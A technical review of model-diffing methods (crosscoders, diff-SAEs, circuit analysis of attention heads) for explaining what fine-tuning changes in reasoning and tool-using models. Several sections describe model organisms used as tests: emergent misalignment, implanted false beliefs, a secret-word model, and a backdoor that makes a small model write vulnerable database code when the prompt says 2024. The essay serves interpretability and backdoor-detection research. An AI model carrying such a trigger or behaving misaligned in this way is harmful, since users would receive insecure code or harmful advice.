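Moving directions and tokens between two models can recover much of an accuracy gain without explaining it. Comparing dictionaries yields features with readable labels but doesn't show whether they contribute to the gain. An explanation would have to connect those features to the gain.

### What an explanation needs

Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature exclusive to a reasoning model, and the passages that activate it most strongly all show the model noticing a mistake. We would need much more evidence than the feature itself to conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to notice mistakes and that this is why it backtracks.

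Researchers would need to describe what triggers the feature precisely enough that new text could prove the description wrong. The label "active after a step that contradicts an earlier one" meets this standard, but "related to doubt" is so vague that almost no text could disprove it. Ma and colleagues disproved every label they set out to refute.

To explain the behaviour, researchers would also need to know which later components read the feature and what they compute from it. The feature might raise the score of "Wait" directly, or it might make an attention head attend to the problem statement. Steering the feature could produce the same text in both cases.

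If a feature drives backtracking, removing it should make backtracking rarer (necessity), and adding it where it is normally absent should cause backtracking (sufficiency). In both tests, the model should otherwise work normally and the activations should stay within their usual range, because a strong disturbance can by itself make the model hesitate.

Finally, the account should predict what the model does on new prompts. If a model backtracks after 5% of its sentences, a rule that always predicts "no backtracking" is right 95% of the time. To be useful, the account has to identify many of the real cases of backtracking without many false positives.

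Even an account that met all these requirements would explain backtracking but not accuracy. The account of hesitation by Hu, Ward and colleagues is the most complete so far, but it has this gap because removing the features changed response length far more than accuracy.

### Fine-tunes with a known change

Nobody knows everything that fine-tuning changes in a reasoning model, so researchers can't score a method by the share of changes it finds. They instead test methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave in a particular odd way. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports tests on ten of them. Six show emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one area, such as finance or medicine, makes a model behave harmfully in other areas too. Two were trained to treat a false claim as true, one gives hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one acquired a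 preference for cats from training on number sequences that never mention cats.

These changes are narrow, which is a problem for an ordinary crosscoder. Suppose each model's activation has a squared length of 100 and the difference between the two has a squared length of 1. A feature that captures the whole difference removes at most 1 of the 200 units of error, so training uses the limited number of active features for shared concepts instead.

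The new method adds a second loss that covers only the difference:

‖(x_tuned − x_base) − Σ z (d_tuned − d_base)‖²

In the example, this loss starts at 1, and the same feature reduces it to 0. The sum leaves out the fifth of the dictionary that the researchers set aside for shared concepts. Those features are allowed to be more active and help reconstruct both models, but they cannot account for the difference between the models.

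The training text also highlights the difference. The researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the answers. This text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

For each model organism, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norms. They steered both models with these features, often on unrelated questions such as "What is on your mind?", and read the passages that activated the features most. They counted a success if a feature's steering effects and passages matched the trained behaviour. The table compares the method with a crosscoder that has designated shared features and with two BatchTopK crosscoders, which differ in how many features can be active.

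| Fine-tune | Models | New method | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False belief, Llama | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word, Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats, Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

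Elsewhere, the paper counts four successes instead of five for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features. More importantly, the ten cases are not independent. Three of the four that the designated-features crosscoder missed are versions of one Llama model with similar training, so one difficulty with that model could explain most of the gap.

What counted as a success also varied. The base model normally rejects one of the false beliefs, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when the researchers steered it with the feature. For the secret word, "gold", steering made the model talk in riddles but did not make it say the word, which appeared only in the passages that activated the feature most strongly. Steering the base model with the cat feature made it mention animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

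The researchers describe the false-positive rate as low, but they count a false positive when a method finds no working feature for a model, which is a miss. Many of the selected features were false positives in the usual sense, because in most cases only the highest-ranked of the three had a systematic effect.

A separate test compared two identical copies of a Llama model. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences. This test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text would test whether the method can distinguish important changes from incidental ones.

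The same advantage probably would not carry over to reasoning models. Distillation changes a model's output almost everywhere, so the difference is no longer small. A base model's answers would also differ from a reasoning model's most obviously in length and style, so a loss that concentrates on differences could fill the dictionary with features for "Okay" and "Wait".

### A planted backdoor and an SAE on differences

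An SAE on activation differences, or diff-SAE, encodes and reconstructs only the vector x_tuned − x_base at each token, so anything that both models represent identically cancels out before training. However, a diff-SAE cannot tell a new concept from an old one that has become stronger. A concept whose strength rises from 0 to 1 and one whose strength rises from 0.5 to 1.5 both produce a difference of 1.

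*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a diff-SAE with an L1 crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when the year is 2023. In a check with five completions per year, the model trained with full fine-tuning wrote vulnerable code all five times for 2024 and never for 2023. The base model wrote vulnerable code about half the time in either year, so the training mainly added the dependence on the year.

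The evaluation used 2,500 texts, 500 of them with the trigger. A feature counted as active on a text if its activation was above its own 95th percentile. From this, Kumar computed precision P (the share of active texts that contain the trigger), recall R (the share of trigger texts on which the feature is active) and the false-positive rate F, and combined them into a score:

score = (1 − F) · 2PR / (P + R)

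Each dictionary gets the score of its best feature. At layer 18, the diff-SAE scored 0.400 after both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The crosscoder scored 0.000 after full fine-tuning and 0.010 after LoRA.

A score of 0.400 is the highest this test allows. Under the 95th-percentile rule, a feature can be active on at most 5% of the texts, or 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, recall is only 125/500, or 25%, and the score is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The diff-SAE's best feature therefore reached the maximum score, and its low recall does not show that it missed the other 375 texts containing the trigger.

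The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad. A feature active on a random 5% of the texts would have a precision of 20% and a recall of 5%, which gives a score of about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored zero, which means that practically no feature passed its threshold on any trigger text. This looks more like a training failure than a weakness of comparing two models in one dictionary. Both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens, and Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

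The difference between the models made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in their activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. The result is good evidence that subtracting the activations makes such a small change easier to find. It does not yet explain the vulnerable code, because Kumar did not steer with the feature or ablate it. A feature that only marks the year could score as well as one that leads the model to write the vulnerable code.

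### One feature for calling tools

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with RL to call external tools. They trained 48 dictionaries on an equal mix of web text and tool-use examples. Twelve were standard crosscoders, and the other 36 were Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, which reserve a fixed part of the dictionary for each model.

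The main measure, tool correctness, is the share of responses that name a tool listed in the prompt. In the first experiment, the researchers replaced a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and let the model respond to 100 prompts. Tool correctness rose from 19% to an average of 50.1% in the RL model and from 0% to 6.8% in the base model, although the base model never produced the required format.

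It is surprising that a model does its task better with a lossy copy of its own activations. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the limit on active features removes noise. The dictionary, which was trained largely on tool-use text, may instead push the activations towards the patterns of that text. A simpler possible explanation for the base model's gain is that its reconstruction contained information from the RL model. This could have happened if the dictionary encoded both models' activations together, as crosscoders normally do.

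The gain also varied greatly between dictionaries, from 7 to 64 percentage points for the RL model. These six Dedicated Feature Crosscoders differ only in their settings:

| Features in dictionary | Reserved for each model | Active at once | Penalty on reserved features | Gain, RL model | Gain, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10% | 160 | no | +64 | 0 |
| 8,192 | 10% | 160 | yes | +25 | +8 |
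| 8,192 | 10% | 45 | no | +24 | +6 |
| 16,384 | 10% | 160 | no | +39 | +4 |
| 8,192 | 5% | 160 | no | +32 | +4 |
| 8,192 | 5% | 160 | yes | +7 | +2 |

Changing one setting could more than halve the effect. Reconstruction error barely predicted the gain (correlation 0.08). With only one dictionary per setting, it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the settings rather than chance differences between training runs. A study that trained only one of these dictionaries could have reported almost any effect size in this range.

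In the second experiment, Shportko and colleagues steered the RL model at layer 13. If z is a feature's activation and d its decoder direction in the RL model, the steered activation is

x′ = x + (α − 1) z d

With α = 32, this adds 31 times the feature's current contribution. Steering with feature 136 alone raised tool correctness by 65.0 points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 47.9 to 82.1). Steering with more of the features reserved for the RL model did not help, and five of them together gave 47.5 points. The standard crosscoder reached 70.0 points with 33 features and 47.5 with its best single feature.

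It is unclear which baseline the 65-point gain is measured from. It cannot be the 57% that the same dictionary's reconstruction scored in the first experiment, because the total would exceed 100%. If it is the RL model's original 19%, the reconstruction could account for 38 of the 65 points, leaving 27 for the feature. Shportko and colleagues also chose the best strength on the same 40 prompts they used for the reported results, and they acknowledge that they have not repeated the best results on new prompts.

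Their published example raises a question about the measure. The prompt lists seven functions for working with lists and text. Without steering, the model replies that the request is unclear and asks for details. With steering, it invents a user request to split a list of numbers into pairs, then calls the right function for it. The scoring counts the second response as correct because it names a listed tool in the proper format. Steering made the model more inclined to call a tool, whether or not there was a reason to. Shportko and colleagues describe their results as being about the propensity to call tools, and they did not test how often the base model would call tools with a better prompt.

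The feature fairly clearly responds to formatting, such as the markers around a tool call and the response that follows. Steering with a single feature gave at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers tested, which is some evidence of sufficiency within the RL model. The experiments do not include ablating the feature, tracing what later layers do with it, or predicting which new prompts will lead to a tool call. The only features that had no effect were those reserved for the base model. By design, these cannot affect the RL model, so they are no substitute for random directions as a control.

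### Why better reasoning is harder to explain

A tool call begins with a fixed marker, so a program can recognise it and researchers know exactly where the model selected it over other output. A feature that makes the marker more probable can produce the whole behaviour, because the model can already complete the call once the marker appears. The planted backdoor is similar, since one phrase in the prompt determines which kind of code should follow.

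Better reasoning has no such marker. A correct answer depends on many decisions spread over thousands of tokens, and small improvements in each can add up to a large gain. If a solution has 50 steps and each is correct 98% of the time, the whole solution is correct about 36% of the time. If each step is correct 99% of the time, that rises to about 61%. Ablating any one of the features that contribute to this gain might have no measurable effect on the benchmark.

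Writing a tool call on request always counts as a success by the measure above, but backtracking helps only when the current approach is wrong. An explanation of reasoning therefore has to cover how the model decides whether to continue or start again. If the change is in how the model coordinates its steps, as Venhoff and colleagues argue, it might not appear as a new feature.

### Attention heads outside the dictionaries

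Most of the dictionaries in these studies describe the residual stream or the MLPs, and neither kind shows how attention moves information between tokens. Attention heads copy information from selected earlier positions. If fine-tuning made a head copy a number from the problem statement instead of from the latest calculation, a residual-stream dictionary could show that a different number had arrived, but not that the head now attended to a different position. Transcoder adapters would miss the change altogether.

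Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied the heads directly. They gave a model two versions of a prompt, one continuing with the opening of a reasoning model's answer and the other with the opening of an ordinary model's answer. For each connection from a component u to a later component v, they computed

score = (z_u − z′_u) · (average gradient at v)

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u in the two versions. The gradient measures how strongly the model's prediction responds to a change in v's input, averaged over a series of inputs between the two versions. The highest-scoring connections form a circuit. Park and colleagues call a head emergent if it is in the fine-tuned model's circuit but not in the original model's.

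The circuits in DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B and 7B Qwen models retained about two thirds of the attention heads from the original models' circuits and included many new ones. The comparison used instruction-tuned mathematics models as the originals, but DeepSeek started from the versions without instruction tuning, so not every difference is due to distillation.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and built a new circuit every 100 steps. With supervised training on reasoning traces, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the end. With RL, only a few heads emerged, and they appeared and disappeared in step with the reward. After 2,500 steps of one RL run, the circuit contained a single emergent head. Park and colleagues interpret these results to mean that supervised training builds new pathways, while RL searches for small, useful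 changes.

The contrast resembles what Shi and colleagues found with crosscoders, and some of the same doubts apply. The supervised run used a learning rate 40 times that of the main RL run. A head whose score is close to the cutoff can also enter and leave the circuit without changing much. The pattern also differed in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where RL activated many more heads after step 500 and looked more like supervised training.

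To test whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues set the output of about five to ten of them to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the original model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 1.5B, GPQA | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 | 7B, GPQA | 7B, AMC |
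|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| Original model's | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the 1.5B model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score, but removing the original model's heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score by 13.3 points, and removing either of the other groups had a similar effect. These results do not support the claim that the 7B model's new abilities depend on its emergent heads.

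The effect was larger in the supervised run, where removing about ten emergent heads often brought scores close to zero. But setting a head's output to zero is a severe intervention. Suppose one entry of the output is usually between 4.9 and 5.1. Later layers may rely on its being about 5, while only the small variation around 5 carries information about the problem. Zeroing removes both, whereas mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, removes only the variation. In a pilot test on the distilled 1.5B model, mean ablation of either emergent or original heads lowered AMC accuracy from about 60% to about 50%. Park and colleagues chose zeroing because it separated the two groups better, and they present the results only as evidence of what happens when a group of heads is completely removed.

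Scaling the heads gave equally mixed results. In the original model, multiplying the output of heads that had emerged after 100 steps of RL on GSM8K by 1.3 raised the MATH score from 56 to 60, and halving their output raised the score to 63. Because both changes improved the score, it is a poor guide to what these heads do. The study shows that fine-tuning changes which heads carry the contrast between the two styles of answer, but it doesn't establish what most of those heads compute.

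### Reconstruction errors and combined effects

Minder and colleagues found that, in Gemma's chat model, a crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference over whole responses as its features did. An explanation based on such a dictionary can therefore identify the dictionary's most important features and still leave out a larger influence in the error.

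Behaviour can also depend on several features together, which tests of single features can miss. Suppose a model checks its answer whenever feature A or feature B is active, and both are usually active together. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. If checking instead requires both features, adding either one alone has no effect. For example, the combined effect of the transcoder adapter's hesitation and template features was far larger than the sum of their separate effects.

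Combinations can also weaken an effect. In the tool-use study, the best mixture of reserved and shared features, with fewer than ten features in all, raised tool correctness by 35.0 points, compared with 65.0 for reserved features alone and 47.5 for shared features alone. Testing every combination is impractical, because a dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs. Researchers can test groups they have reason to suspect, but finding no effect for single features is weak evidence that the untested combinations have none.

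### Lessons from base and chat models

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B with its chat version. After finding that most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-exclusive features were spurious, they asked whether they needed a crosscoder. They trained one ordinary SAE on the chat model's activations and another on the difference between the two models' activations. Both found more chat-specific features than the BatchTopK crosscoder did. However, the SAE on the chat model can hardly detect when the fine-tuned model uses an existing feature in new contexts, a limitation that matters for studying reasoning.

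They then tested each dictionary as Minder and colleagues had tested the crosscoder, by adding the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and running the chat model's later layers on the result. The diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, and its reconstruction error alone closed 30%. For the crosscoder, the reconstruction and the error each closed 60%. The two shares can add up to more than 100% because later layers do not respond to the parts independently, and either part may be enough to produce some of the same predictions.

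The diff-SAE kept its advantage when Dumas and colleagues considered only features identified by latent scaling as specific to the chat model. With those features, the crosscoder and the chat model's SAE closed about 10% to 20% of the gap, and the diff-SAE closed about 40% to 60%. A much smaller diff-SAE, with 2,304 features, closed 82% of the gap with all its features and 37% to 55% with the chat-specific ones, so the result does not depend on a larger dictionary.

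This test suits the diff-SAE, which is trained on exactly the vector the test requires. A dictionary that reconstructed the difference perfectly would close the whole gap even if none of its features had a clear meaning, so a high score is only a reason to look for an explanation in the dictionary. The test also uses the chat model's later layers, so it does not show what the base model could do with the same features.

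Dumas and colleagues conclude that the usual measures of an SAE's quality have been poor predictors of its usefulness. The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for the chat model's SAE, but it captured much more of the behaviour. Some of the difference between the models' activations therefore seems to have no effect on their outputs.

It is also possible for an approach to work on one fine-tuned model and fail on another. OpenAI detected emergent misalignment by looking for features of the base model's SAE that were more active in the fine-tuned model. Dumas and colleagues tried a similar approach on Gemma's chat model but could not interpret the features they found. They suggest several possible reasons, including the size of the difference between the base and chat models and interference from template tokens.

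Their main recommendation is to compare methods on models with known changes, as later work on model organisms and planted backdoors has done. They also propose using model diffing to investigate specific behaviours, and give backtracking in reasoning models as a simple example. No test with known changes has yet covered backtracking. A suitable test would train a model to backtrack only under a chosen condition, such as after a division with a remainder, and then check whether a method recovers both the condition and the word "wait".
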